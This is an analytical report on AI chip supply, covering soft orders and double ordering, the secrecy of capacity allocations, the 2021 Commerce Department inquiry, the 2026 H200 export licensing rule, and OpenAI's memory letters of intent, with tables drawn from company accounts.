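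Cisco's *Selected Financial Data* (2001) reports a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, including components the company had promised to buy. Because parts had been scarce, Cisco had built up stocks and signed purchase commitments based on its demand forecasts, but the expected sales never came. By July 2001 it had settled commitments for which it had set aside $329 million, and it recovered $129 million of that because the settlements cost less than expected. A component maker that had counted every commitment as a future sale would have overestimated its revenue.

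It is unclear how much of the problem came from double ordering. Erica Plambeck, one of the researchers behind the work on reputation and soft orders, told MHL News, a logistics trade publication, that duplicate orders had made it hard for Cisco and other companies to estimate demand. She added that Intel and other chip companies regarded bookings data as irrelevant for the same reason. She explained that a supplier that doesn't recognise duplicates counts them as real demand and, when customers cancel them, concludes that it lost sales by being too slow. Both mistakes encourage it to build too much capacity.

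Cisco itself blamed a sudden fall in demand, and there is good evidence for that too. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that large telephone companies had cut their spending and that some smaller ones had failed. Customers that had ordered exactly what they needed in the autumn of 2000 might still have cancelled by spring. The $2.25 billion is therefore the cost of planning for demand that disappeared for any reason, and can't be used to estimate the number of duplicate orders.

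### The shortage and glut of 2021 to 2023

Chip suppliers tried to protect themselves better during the 2021 shortage. Microchip, an American maker of microcontrollers, offered priority to customers that placed 12 months of orders they could not cancel. When demand weakened in 2023, it let some customers postpone or cancel orders anyway. Its quarterly sales fell from $2.29 billion in the three months to June 2023 to $1.24 billion a year later.

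GlobalFoundries, a foundry that had signed multi-year supply agreements, also renegotiated with customers that no longer needed the agreed volumes. Some paid for wafers they did not take, and the foundry counted those payments as revenue even though it delivered no chips for them. When a supplier instead agreed to spread deliveries over more years, the next year's production could fall while the contract's total volume stayed the same. Suppliers had reason to be flexible, because a customer forced to take unwanted chips would use up its stock before ordering again, and might look for another supplier.

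### Measured conversion rates

The two equipment studies provide measured rates at which forecasts became purchases.

| Study | Data collected | Suppliers | Soft orders | Share that became firm orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 18 months from January 1999 | 1 | 143 | 70% |
| Terwiesch and colleagues | September 1999 to July 2001 | 78 | 3,031 | 53% |

The studies share four researchers, overlap in time and probably concern the same chip manufacturer, so they aren't independent confirmations of each other. The lower rate comes from a period that extended into the 2001 slump, which may explain part of the difference, as may the mix of suppliers. The share of forecasts that customers honour is likely to change with the market, and a rate measured during a boom would be too high for the slump that follows.

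There appear to be no published equivalents of these rates for foundry wafers, HBM or CoWoS capacity. Multiplying an AI company's forecast by 53% or 70% would be a guess, because the equipment studies counted orders for individual machines, which the customer could cancel for free. The rates are even less suitable for capacity reservations, where a customer that cancelled would lose a deposit or have to pay anyway.

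The statistical model in the larger study correctly predicted the fate of more than 70% of soft orders, compared with 53% for assuming that every order would go ahead. The odds of cancellation were about 75% lower for development factories' orders than for other orders, and about 70% higher for orders of machines that handled the then-new 300 mm wafers. Forecasts for a new generation of AI chips may likewise be less reliable than forecasts for one already in production, though nobody seems to have measured this.

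After the study raised concerns about trust, the chip manufacturer began giving suppliers forecasts as ranges instead of single figures. Unlike a single figure, a range such as "between 5 and 10 machines this year" shows the supplier how uncertain the customer is.

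## Why allocations are secret and what governments have obtained

The equipment studies were possible because a large chip manufacturer shared its order records with researchers. No foundry, memory maker or AI chip designer appears to have shared its capacity allocations with them. Doing so would reveal commercially sensitive information, and several areas of law make these companies more cautious. Governments can ask for more than researchers can. The US Commerce Department questioned chip companies about customers and allocation in 2021, and since January 2026 it has made some exports to China depend on whether US customers have enough supply. Neither step has made public how much capacity any customer holds.

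### Who would lose from disclosure

A chip designer that disclosed its allocation would reveal its launch plans. A rival that could see wafer starts would learn of a new product, and roughly how many units to expect, four to seven months before the first sales. It could then cut its own prices or bring forward an announcement. Customers could also benefit. For example, a cloud company that knew Nvidia had reserved far more capacity than it had orders for might wait for a discount.

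A supplier that disclosed its allocations would weaken its bargaining position. Suppose a packaging company has sold 85 of next year's 100 units of capacity at 12 each. A buyer who believes the line is nearly full may pay 12 for the last 15 units, while one who knows they are unsold may hold out for 10. Selling them at 10 would cost the supplier 30. If the other customers learned of the lower price and negotiated it too, the supplier would lose another 170.

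Disclosure would also help rivals outbid each other. If a designer has offered a deposit of 3 a unit for the last 15 units, a competitor that knows both numbers can offer 4 and take them, gaining the chips the designer would have made.

Some companies would benefit if allocations were public. A small customer could find out whether it was getting a smaller fraction of its order than Nvidia was, and a start-up could judge whether it was worth asking for capacity at all. But most of the companies that hold the data would be worse off if it were disclosed.

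### Why some figures leak

The same companies can gain when a favorable figure gets out. A designer that seems to have secured plenty of capacity reassures investors that it can meet its sales targets, and may discourage a competitor from entering the market. A report that a supplier's lines are full helps it charge higher prices and justify new factories. It may also bring in larger orders, since customers exaggerate their needs when they expect a shortage. Individual sources have their own motives, such as owning shares in one of the companies.

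Leaked figures can therefore mislead even when each one is accurate. Suppose a designer's allocation rises from 100 to 120 in March, falls to 90 in June and recovers to 110 in September. If sources talk only about increases, the press will report a gain of 20 in March and another gain of 20 in September. A reader who adds both to the original 100 will put the allocation at 140, when it is actually 110. The supplier knows the correct figure but has usually promised not to discuss its customers.

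### Confidentiality, securities and competition law

That promise is normally a clause in the manufacturing contract, and trade-secret law reinforces it. US federal law protects business information if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An allocation can meet both conditions. An employee who sells an allocation figure to a rival risks prosecution, and a company that discusses its allocations freely may lose the protection.

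Securities law requires some disclosure but lets companies leave out many of the numbers a forecaster wants. A company that files full reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish contracts on which its business substantially depends. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission to redact terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential, though SEC staff can still ask to see the full text. The public may therefore learn that a customer must pay for a minimum volume but not what the minimum is, although company accounts do give total purchase commitments.

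Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, prohibits US companies from giving important unpublished information to selected investors or analysts. Companies may share it with a business partner that has agreed to keep it confidential, so Nvidia can send TSMC an unpublished forecast. Regulation FD doesn't cover foreign companies such as TSMC, but laws against fraud and insider dealing apply to them.

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, rivals can break the law simply by exchanging information about current and future production capacity, whether or not prices rise. The guidelines also cover exchanges through a shared supplier, so TSMC could create a legal problem by telling AMD how much packaging capacity Nvidia had reserved. Memory makers have particular reason to be careful, because Samsung, Hynix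 and others paid more than $700 million in US fines for fixing memory prices around the turn of the century. Old figures and genuine industry totals carry less legal risk, because a company can't easily use them to predict what a particular rival will do.

### The 2021 inquiry

The Commerce Department tried to obtain company-level data during the 2021 shortage. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply* (2021) on 24 September and gave companies until 8 November to reply. The bureau wanted to find bottlenecks and "potential inconsistent demand signals", which would include the inflated and duplicate orders that theory predicts. It asked suppliers and buyers separate questions.

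| Subject | Asked of suppliers | Asked of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Annual sales for 2019 to 2021; the past month's sales of the products with the largest backlogs | Purchases in 2019 and 2021; what they would buy in the next six months without shortages, and what they expected to get |
| Customers and contracts | The top three customers for each of those products, and each one's share of sales | The usual length of purchase commitments, and how it differed for scarce products |
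| Timing | Delivery times in 2019 and 2021, for each production step | Delivery times, and whether suppliers had gone back on promised deliveries |
| Stock | Days of finished, unfinished and incoming products | Days of chips in stock |
| Scarcity | How they allocated supply; spare capacity; plans to expand | Production they had delayed or refused; which chips were scarcest |

Complete answers would have shown many allocations from the side of both the supplier and the customer. They would also have let the department look for double ordering. If two suppliers each reported a backlog of 100 units for the same customer, and the customer said it needed 100 in total, half of the combined backlog was probably duplicate. But the department could make that comparison only if suppliers named their customers.

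A company could keep its answers confidential by filing two versions, one for the government and one for the public with the sensitive parts removed. It had to mark each confidential page and explain the legal basis for withholding it. The inquiry still met resistance in Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, told US officials that the request was too broad and covered trade secrets. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said that the company would not leak sensitive information, especially about its customers. The Department of Commerce described the request as voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that she might force companies to comply if they didn't cooperate.

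The largest Asian suppliers eventually replied but withheld the information most sensitive to their customers. TSMC said its submission disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly left out customer information as well, and SK Hynix gave inventory levels for broad product categories instead of individual products.

More than 150 companies replied, including nearly every major chip producer, according to the Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security had planned for 100, according to *Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), the paperwork for approving the questionnaire. The department praised the quality of the answers but was still pursuing companies that had not replied or had answered less fully than their peers.

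It published only overall findings. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was "as much as 17% higher" than in 2019, though the department said in a statement that month that the increase was up to 20%. The main bottleneck was wafer production capacity. The worst shortages were in older types of chip, such as microcontrollers made on 40 to 250 nanometre processes.

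These numbers describe products that buyers had identified as problems, so they overstate the general chip shortage. The demand figure came from buyers, who had reason to exaggerate their needs, and the department was using the results to ask Congress for $52 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. The fall in stocks is probably the firmest finding, because a company can count what is in its warehouse. The findings don't give any company's allocation, or even break down the methods suppliers used to allocate capacity. They barely cover the packaging and memory used in AI chips.

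### The supply condition on H200 exports

The department's next attempt concerned AI chips directly. Nvidia's H200 chip went on sale before its Blackwell generation. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump approved the H200 for sale to China in December 2025, and that Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of the proceeds.

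The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule on 15 January. Until then, the bureau presumed it would refuse a license. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 scores about 15,800.

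Applicants must meet conditions on security, end users and testing, and three more on supply. They must certify, with supporting data, that

- they will not fill Chinese orders if this would delay any existing or new order from a US customer, for use in the United States, for any of their advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times;
- making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for US users;
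- exports to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what they have shipped for use in the United States.

The first condition would be very strict if the bureau read it literally. Nvidia cannot meet demand, so some US customers are presumably waiting for chips. But shipping a finished H200 to China doesn't necessarily delay a US customer that ordered Vera Rubin. The rule also doesn't define a normal delivery time. If the wait grows from 20 weeks to 40 for everybody, an exporter might argue that 40 weeks is now normal and nobody has been delayed.

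The second condition depends on what a factory would have made otherwise. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes, so it could plausibly have made Blackwell wafers instead of new H200 wafers. But selling finished chips takes no further foundry capacity, and Nvidia could have exported a large number of H200s from its reported stock of about 700,000. The condition mentions foundry capacity but not HBM, so diverting scarce memory would matter mainly if it delayed a US order and so broke the first condition.

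The 50% cap is easier to calculate. A designer that had shipped 1,000,000 units of a chip for use in the United States could export 500,000. The cap is measured in units in the rule's introduction and in total processing performance in its legal text, but both measures give the same result for a single model whose performance hasn't changed. Read literally, the legal text might also include other advanced chips sent to China in the capped total, which would leave less room for H200s. Under either reading, the cap has little to do with current scarcity, because it is based on all US shipments since the model went on sale. Designers may also struggle to establish how many of their chips are in use in the United States, since server makers in Taiwan buy so many of them.

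The bureau says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It could check the first condition by comparing the delivery dates promised to US customers before and after each shipment to China, and the second by asking for TSMC's records of H200 wafer starts. If TSMC started no H200 wafers after a certain date, the exports came from stock or from wafers already in production. The rule requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample of each shipment, but the laboratory checks only the chips' performance. The bureau also seems to have expected little paperwork, since it estimated that 100 extra applications a year would add 28.3 hours of work, or about 17 minutes each.

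An approval is weak evidence that US supply was sufficient. An applicant can promise to supply the certification later, but before exporting, so the bureau may grant a license before seeing the evidence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. According to Stanciuc's summary, two of the three said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Neither account gives the grounds for those objections, so they may not have concerned supply.

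### From applications to deliveries

License applications are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some in November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. Some of the other applications may have been pending rather than refused.

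The documents are unusually specific about buyers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to BYD, a total of 272,000. It also lists 300,000 AMD chips for four buyers. The article doesn't assign the remaining 307,000 or so approved chips to a seller. Even if all of them were Nvidia's, its total would be about 579,000, less than its reported stock of H200s. Nvidia could probably have filled all its licenses without new wafers, but it is unclear whether AMD could have.

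The tables, dated 11 May, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped", and deliveries remained small for months. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Chinese government was limiting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August and says most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. He puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips, compared with 75,000 in the May tables. Later licenses might explain the difference.

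Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to October and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the chips cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 of them, or roughly a third of the 272,000 approvals listed under its name. Anyone who had treated the 3.4 million as future deliveries would have overestimated deliveries by that date by a factor of more than 30, though counting AMD's sales would narrow the gap somewhat.

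The rule appears to remain in force, but it may change. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Lawmakers disagreed. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that in December, after questioning Nvidia's former chief executive, they moved to speed up a package of new controls.

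### Checking figures without publishing them

Governments and industry groups have tried ways to use allocation data without exposing individual companies. The 2021 inquiry collected confidential responses. Its main weakness was that suppliers decided what to leave out, which a legal duty to reply would help prevent. Comparing buyers' responses with suppliers' would help catch errors and duplicate orders, but only if the responses named customers.

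Industry groups have long published totals. Chip companies report their sales to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which publishes figures for the whole market. A similar programme, Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics, collected factory capacity and utilisation until it closed in the early 2010s, after TSMC and other Taiwanese companies left.

Publishing only totals does little to protect companies' secrets in a market as concentrated as AI chips. Suppose three customers use 60, 30 and 10 units of a packaging line, and the supplier publishes the total of 100. The second customer can subtract its own 30 and infer that the largest uses at most 70, about 17% above the true figure. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when the amount left after removing the two largest contributors is too small compared with the largest. Here the remaining 10 is about 17% of 60, so an agency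 with a 20% threshold would withhold the total. Suppliers face a similar problem, because TSMC does so much of the advanced packaging that an industry total would come close to revealing its own figure. Publishing two years late would protect most launch plans but make the number less useful to forecasters.

An independent auditor could instead inspect an exporter's order book and wafer records, then certify that exports to China had not delayed any US delivery, without publishing the records. The H200 rule already uses this arrangement to check chip performance, through laboratories that must have no financial stake in the sale. Financial auditors already examine companies' inventories and purchase commitments, but nobody seems to have tried an independent audit of capacity allocations.

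Researchers working on international AI agreements have proposed monitoring chip factories. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested that governments track chips through the supply chain so that no country could secretly build up a large stock. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues included factory inspections in a list of possible verification methods. No government appears to have tried this for AI chips. Outsiders disagree about how many AI chips Huawei makes, and inspections could settle the question only if China allowed them.

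Inspectors would need to check a factory's yield as well as count its wafers. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each and reports a yield of 70%, it should produce 420,000 working dies. If inspectors can only establish that the yield is between 65% and 75%, the true number could be between 390,000 and 450,000, and the factory could hide up to 30,000 dies by understating its yield. Counting the rejected dies and finished packages would narrow that range. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows sites to cover sensitive equipment during some inspections, and a chip agreement could similarly let factories hide their manufacturing methods. Inspectors would still learn the factory's yield, which foundries guard closely.

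## Letters of intent and announced deals

Companies that keep their allocations confidential still announce some of their plans, but the announcements tend to give a large round number without stating who has to buy what, or when. In the best-known example in AI hardware, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest memory makers, on 1 October 2025, with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month. News reports put this at about 40% of world output, and some described that share as already taken. By November 2026, no binding contract for that volume had become public.

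### The letters of 1 October 2025

The wafers carry DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, which manufacturers also stack to make HBM. The letters were part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building AI data centers. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to produce more advanced memory, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month at an accelerated capacity rollout". Read literally, the figure is the suppliers' production target. OpenAI called the output critical for its models, but it did not promise to buy the wafers or say that all of them were meant for OpenAI. It gave no price, date or split between the two suppliers, and said that details would follow.

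Other accounts described the number as OpenAI's demand. *OpenAI Partners With Korea’s Samsung, SK Hynix on Stargate, Memory Chips, More* (Crouse, 2025) describes projected demand "reaching up to" 900,000. The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI’s $500 billion Stargate project* attributes the number to OpenAI's forecast of what Stargate would need. A South Korean presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, said OpenAI was "seeking to order" that many, according to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*. It matters whether the number is a supplier's production target or a customer's forecast, because the target can include memory for other customers and the forecast can exceed what the customer ever orders.

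The letters also covered much more than memory. *OpenAI and Samsung Sign Agreement to Build Global AI Infrastructure* (Hamberger, 2025) reports that Samsung's letter involved four companies in the group, of which only Samsung Electronics was to supply chips. The others were to help design, build and run data centers, possibly including floating ones.

### How a target became a purchase

The wording became firmer as other outlets repeated the story. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* was fairly careful, saying that demand "could grow to" 900,000 wafers and that this "may represent" around 40% of output. DIGITIMES described OpenAI as "securing" its memory supplies, and Introl's *Samsung and SK Hynix Join Stargate* described the two suppliers as "committing" to the volume. The clearest example is The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global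 RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. The article correctly explains that neither side had to buy or deliver any chips, so "locked up" seems inaccurate.

Some reports also changed the unit. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ropes in Samsung, SK Hynix to source memory chips for Stargate* refers to 900,000 high-bandwidth memory chips a month. A wafer holds several hundred memory chips, so at 600 per wafer this would be only 1,500 wafers, less than 0.1% of world output. Contrary Research claims that OpenAI agreed to buy raw, uncut wafers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention such a sale, and the claim may come from a misunderstanding of "wafer starts", the usual unit of factory capacity.

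### Where 40% and 56% come from

If 900,000 wafers a month are 40% of world output, the total is 2.25 million. Tom's Hardware based its percentage on figures from TechInsights, a research firm that put total 300 mm wafer capacity at 10 million a month in 2025 and gave DRAM a 22% share, or 2.07 million. But 22% of 10 million is 2.2 million, so the 2.07 million figure is probably from an earlier year with a smaller total. 900,000 is close to 40% of either figure.

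Another estimate is that the target equals 56% of world output, which implies a total of only about 1.6 million wafers a month. The capacity estimate used for this percentage is unclear. It may leave out Chinese and smaller makers and count only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, whose combined DRAM capacity was very roughly 1.6 million wafers a month in 2025.

| Total used | Wafers per month | 900,000 as a share |
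|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, probably 2024 | 2.07 million | 43% |
| All DRAM, 2025 | 2.2 million | 41% |
| Total implied by "40%" | 2.25 million | 40% |
| Total implied by "56%" | 1.6 million | 56% |
| All DRAM in 2029, if capacity grows 8% a year from 2.25 million | 3.06 million | 29% |
| HBM only, 2025 | Less than 450,000 | More than 200% |

The last row follows from Introl's statement that the target was more than double the world's HBM capacity. That comparison would make sense only if all the wafers were for HBM, and they probably weren't. DIGITIMES reports that the agreement covered both DRAM and HBM, and Tom's Hardware expected it to include ordinary server memory. The TechInsights total also includes both DRAM and HBM, so the 40% figure at least compares the same kinds of memory.

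A rough calculation suggests that the target can't have been for HBM alone in the near future. If each wafer yields 350 working memory dies of 3 gigabytes each, production would be enough for about 3.3 million Nvidia B300 accelerators a month, or 39 million a year. By comparison, at 16 accelerators per wafer, the CoWoS wafers that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would have held at most about 10 million for all customers.

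The timing behind the 40% figure is less sound, because it appears to divide future demand by present capacity. Particle News' *OpenAI signs LOIs with Samsung, SK on memory supply* dates the projected need "toward 2029". If DRAM capacity grew by 8% a year until then, the same 900,000 wafers a month would be 29% of the total. The two suppliers also could not have met the target quickly, because together they probably had capacity for around 1.2 million DRAM wafers a month in 2025. Giving OpenAI 900,000 of those would have meant dropping most of their other customers.

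The deal's reported value also fits a later date for reaching 900,000 wafers a month. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog cites an estimate of more than 100 trillion won, or $71.3 billion, over four years. At 900,000 wafers a month, OpenAI would receive 43.2 million wafers in that time, for about $1,650 each. DRAM makers' total sales in 2024 came to nearly $4,000 per wafer of capacity. At $4,000 a wafer, $71.3 billion would buy an average of about 370,000 wafers a month. Deliveries that rose steadily from zero to 900,000 a month over four years would average 450,000, which is much closer to 370,000 than a constant 900,000 would be.

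### Altman's remarks and the visit to Seoul

In late October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison that it was "quite terrible" for people to keep scarce DRAM in their own computers and use it 5% of the time (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*; quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM*). He argued that data centers would use the same memory more fully. After a small outcry, he said the comment had been taken out of context and that he wanted there to be enough memory for everyone, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments*. The remark shows that Altman considers memory scarce, but it was about home computers and does not show how much memory OpenAI has bought.

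On 31 October Altman met about 50 Samsung executives near Seoul, then had lunch with the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix. Samsung called its meeting an AI seminar, and neither company announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, still described the 2025 agreements as preliminary and the 900,000 as "a production target, not a binding order". There is no public evidence of a contract near the size of the target, though the companies may have signed supply contracts privately, since OpenAI does not publish full accounts and memory makers rarely name their customers.

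Altman's answers to the executives' questions are more informative than the podcast. A Korean newspaper report by 임 and 김 (2026), in *[단독]샘 올트먼 "AI 수요 중복 계산, 단기적 기복 있어"..삼성 사장단에 변동성 경고* is based on a record of them. Asked whether demand for AI, memory and data centers might level off over the next five to ten years, Altman said there would be ups and downs in the short term. He said demand had been double-counted, referring to worries about a bubble in "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI processors. He added that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving the large increases, so there could be a supply shock and an unsettled period. But he expected enormous long-term growth and urged more investment in the chip supply chain.

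Altman's admission that some demand isn't real supports the theory of double ordering. He would presumably like memory makers to build more, so the admission goes against his interest, which makes it more believable. But he may also have had a reason to make it, because suppliers who believe that only two customers matter are more likely to put OpenAI near the front of the queue. He gave no estimate of how much demand was duplicated.

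By then OpenAI was negotiating in a much tighter market. Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027, Jie reports, and SK Hynix described its production through 2029 as effectively accounted for. SK Hynix was counting volumes still under negotiation as well as firm contracts, so it may not have sold all three years of output. Its head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said customers were requesting more than twice what it could supply, though these requests may also be inflated.

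### The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals

The memory letters came amid a series of announcements. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* lists Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle among OpenAI's partners that autumn, and Broadcom followed a few days later. Volumes in the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom chip deals were stated in gigawatts of electrical power, and the deals differed considerably in how binding they were.

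| Partner and date | Announced volume | Legal form | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 22 September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts, with up to $100 billion of investment by Nvidia | Letter of intent | Nvidia agreed a $30 billion investment in February 2026 |
| AMD, 6 October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Signed agreement, with rights to AMD shares | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom, 13 October 2025 | 10 gigawatts | Term sheet for the installation of OpenAI's own chips | Broadcom expected most of the volume from 2027 to 2029 |

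Nvidia planned to invest its $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt. Two months after the announcement, Nvidia warned investors that the two companies might never reach a definitive agreement. In February 2026 it agreed instead to put $30 billion into OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. OpenAI said at the time that it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, half the capacity in the letter. Nvidia has since started shipping Vera Rubin, but its published sales figures don't show how many systems were for OpenAI.

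AMD's deal gave OpenAI a stronger reason to follow through. AMD granted it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns that right in steps as it deploys more chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. At $200 a share, the full grant would be worth about $32 billion. OpenAI would miss out on this reward if it took too few chips, whereas a customer with an ordinary reservation would lose its deposit. AMD has to account for the shares as OpenAI earns them, so its financial reports should eventually provide some evidence of deliveries.

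Broadcom is helping OpenAI develop its own accelerator. In December 2025, soon after announcing their 10-gigawatt deal, Broadcom told investors that the figure reflected a shared view of where the companies were heading and that it expected little revenue from the deal in 2026. A forecaster who had spread the 10 gigawatts evenly from the announcement to the end of 2029 would have assumed more than 2 gigawatts in the first year.

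Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for measuring chip supply. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 10 gigawatts will power 5 million accelerators. At 3 kilowatts each, it will power only 3.3 million. A deal for a fixed number of gigawatts therefore implies fewer chips if later generations use more power.

Adding the announcements together counts some capacity twice. The three chip deals total 26 gigawatts, but OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and other data center companies are partly for buildings that will hold the same chips. The memory letters may also overlap with the chip deals, because Nvidia buys the HBM for its own accelerators and has made large binding commitments to memory suppliers. If the 900,000 wafers included memory for Nvidia systems that OpenAI planned to use, adding them to Nvidia's purchases would overstate demand.

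OpenAI's total plans have changed too. By late 2025 the announced deals came to about $1.4 trillion. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* calls this sum a "commitment", in quotation marks, and OpenAI was never legally bound to pay it. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. The larger sum covered about eight years and the smaller about five, so the yearly average fell by roughly a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion. Some of that drop may only reflect plans to spend more in the later years.

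### Effects on prices and investment

A non-binding letter of intent can still affect supply if other companies act on it. For example, memory makers might build new factories because they expect OpenAI to buy the output, and computer makers might stock up on memory because they expect OpenAI's purchases to cause a shortage.

Stockpiling by computer makers can raise memory prices even if OpenAI never takes delivery of a wafer. Suppose they normally hold eight weeks' worth of memory and increase that to twelve over one quarter. They will buy 17 weeks' worth in 13 weeks, or 31% more than usual. Suppliers can't increase output that fast, so prices rise, which seems to confirm that a shortage was coming.

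Events after the letters fit this account. Samsung's and SK Hynix's share prices rose sharply on the announcements, according to Particle News. The Deep Dive reports that DRAM contract prices surged afterwards, and Introl puts the increase for server memory at 60 to 70%. In December 2025, Micron announced it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand.

The rise in share prices is the best evidence of a direct effect because it came so soon after the news. It shows that investors expected higher profits, though they may have expected those profits to come from higher prices as much as from larger sales.

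The case is weaker for memory prices, which were already rising before October. Memory makers had been moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM and phasing out older types. In September 2025, market analysts expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 8 to 13% in the last quarter of the year. By November they expected 18 to 23%. The letters can't explain the increase forecast in September, because OpenAI hadn't signed them yet. They may have contributed to the higher forecast in November, but cloud companies were also increasing their server orders during those weeks, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

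Micron was not a party to the letters, and it said it was closing Crucial because demand had grown from data centers, which are larger and more profitable customers. It might well have made the same decision without OpenAI's letters. The Deep Dive presents the closure as a sign of how the market interpreted the letters, but the main evidence for this is that the closure came after them.

There is even less evidence that the letters affected investment. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Korean newspaper report that SK Hynix was expected to make a significant share of OpenAI's wafers and was strengthening its position with new factories, including one called M15X. But SK Hynix had announced the M15X investment in April 2024, about 18 months before the letters. Attributing a factory to the letters would require a plan that a supplier adopted or enlarged after October 2025, and some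 sign that it would not have done so anyway. Such a sign is hard to find when other customers are also asking for more than suppliers can make.

Memory makers also had good reason not to add capacity based on the letters alone. They had lost billions of dollars in the glut of 2023, and the letters would not protect them from another. The letters could still have influenced a supplier that was close to expanding for other reasons. A new memory factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so any capacity that suppliers approved because of the letters would probably start producing in late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the letters could affect AI chip supply mainly by encouraging suppliers to convert existing lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which would leave less memory for phones and computers.

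## What company accounts show about reserved capacity

Unlike OpenAI, Nvidia and TSMC publish full accounts, which include their sales and inventories. Nvidia also reports how much it has promised to pay its suppliers. Auditors check the annual accounts in full but don't audit Nvidia's quarterly statements. Regulators can punish false figures in either. Company filings are therefore better evidence than press releases or leaks. However, they give totals in dollars, and forecasters need to know how many chips there are and how they are allocated.

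### Lines that bear on capacity

| Line in the accounts | What it proves | How firm it is | When it becomes output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | The company has agreed to buy goods or capacity | Varies; the company may be able to cancel or postpone some of them | Within months, or after several years if the supplier has to build first |
| Prepayments to suppliers | The company has paid for future supply | Firm, since it usually loses the money if it doesn't buy | Often a year or more later |
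| Customer deposits | A customer has paid the company in advance | Firm for the amount paid | For Nvidia, mostly within months |
| Raw materials | Parts have arrived | The parts exist, but the company may not use them | Probably in one or two quarters |
| Work in process | Production has started | Some units will fail | Probably within a quarter |
| Finished goods | Working products exist | Output is certain, but sales are not | Already output |
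| Provisions for excess stock and orders | Managers no longer expect to use or sell something | An estimate, which they can revise | Possibly never |

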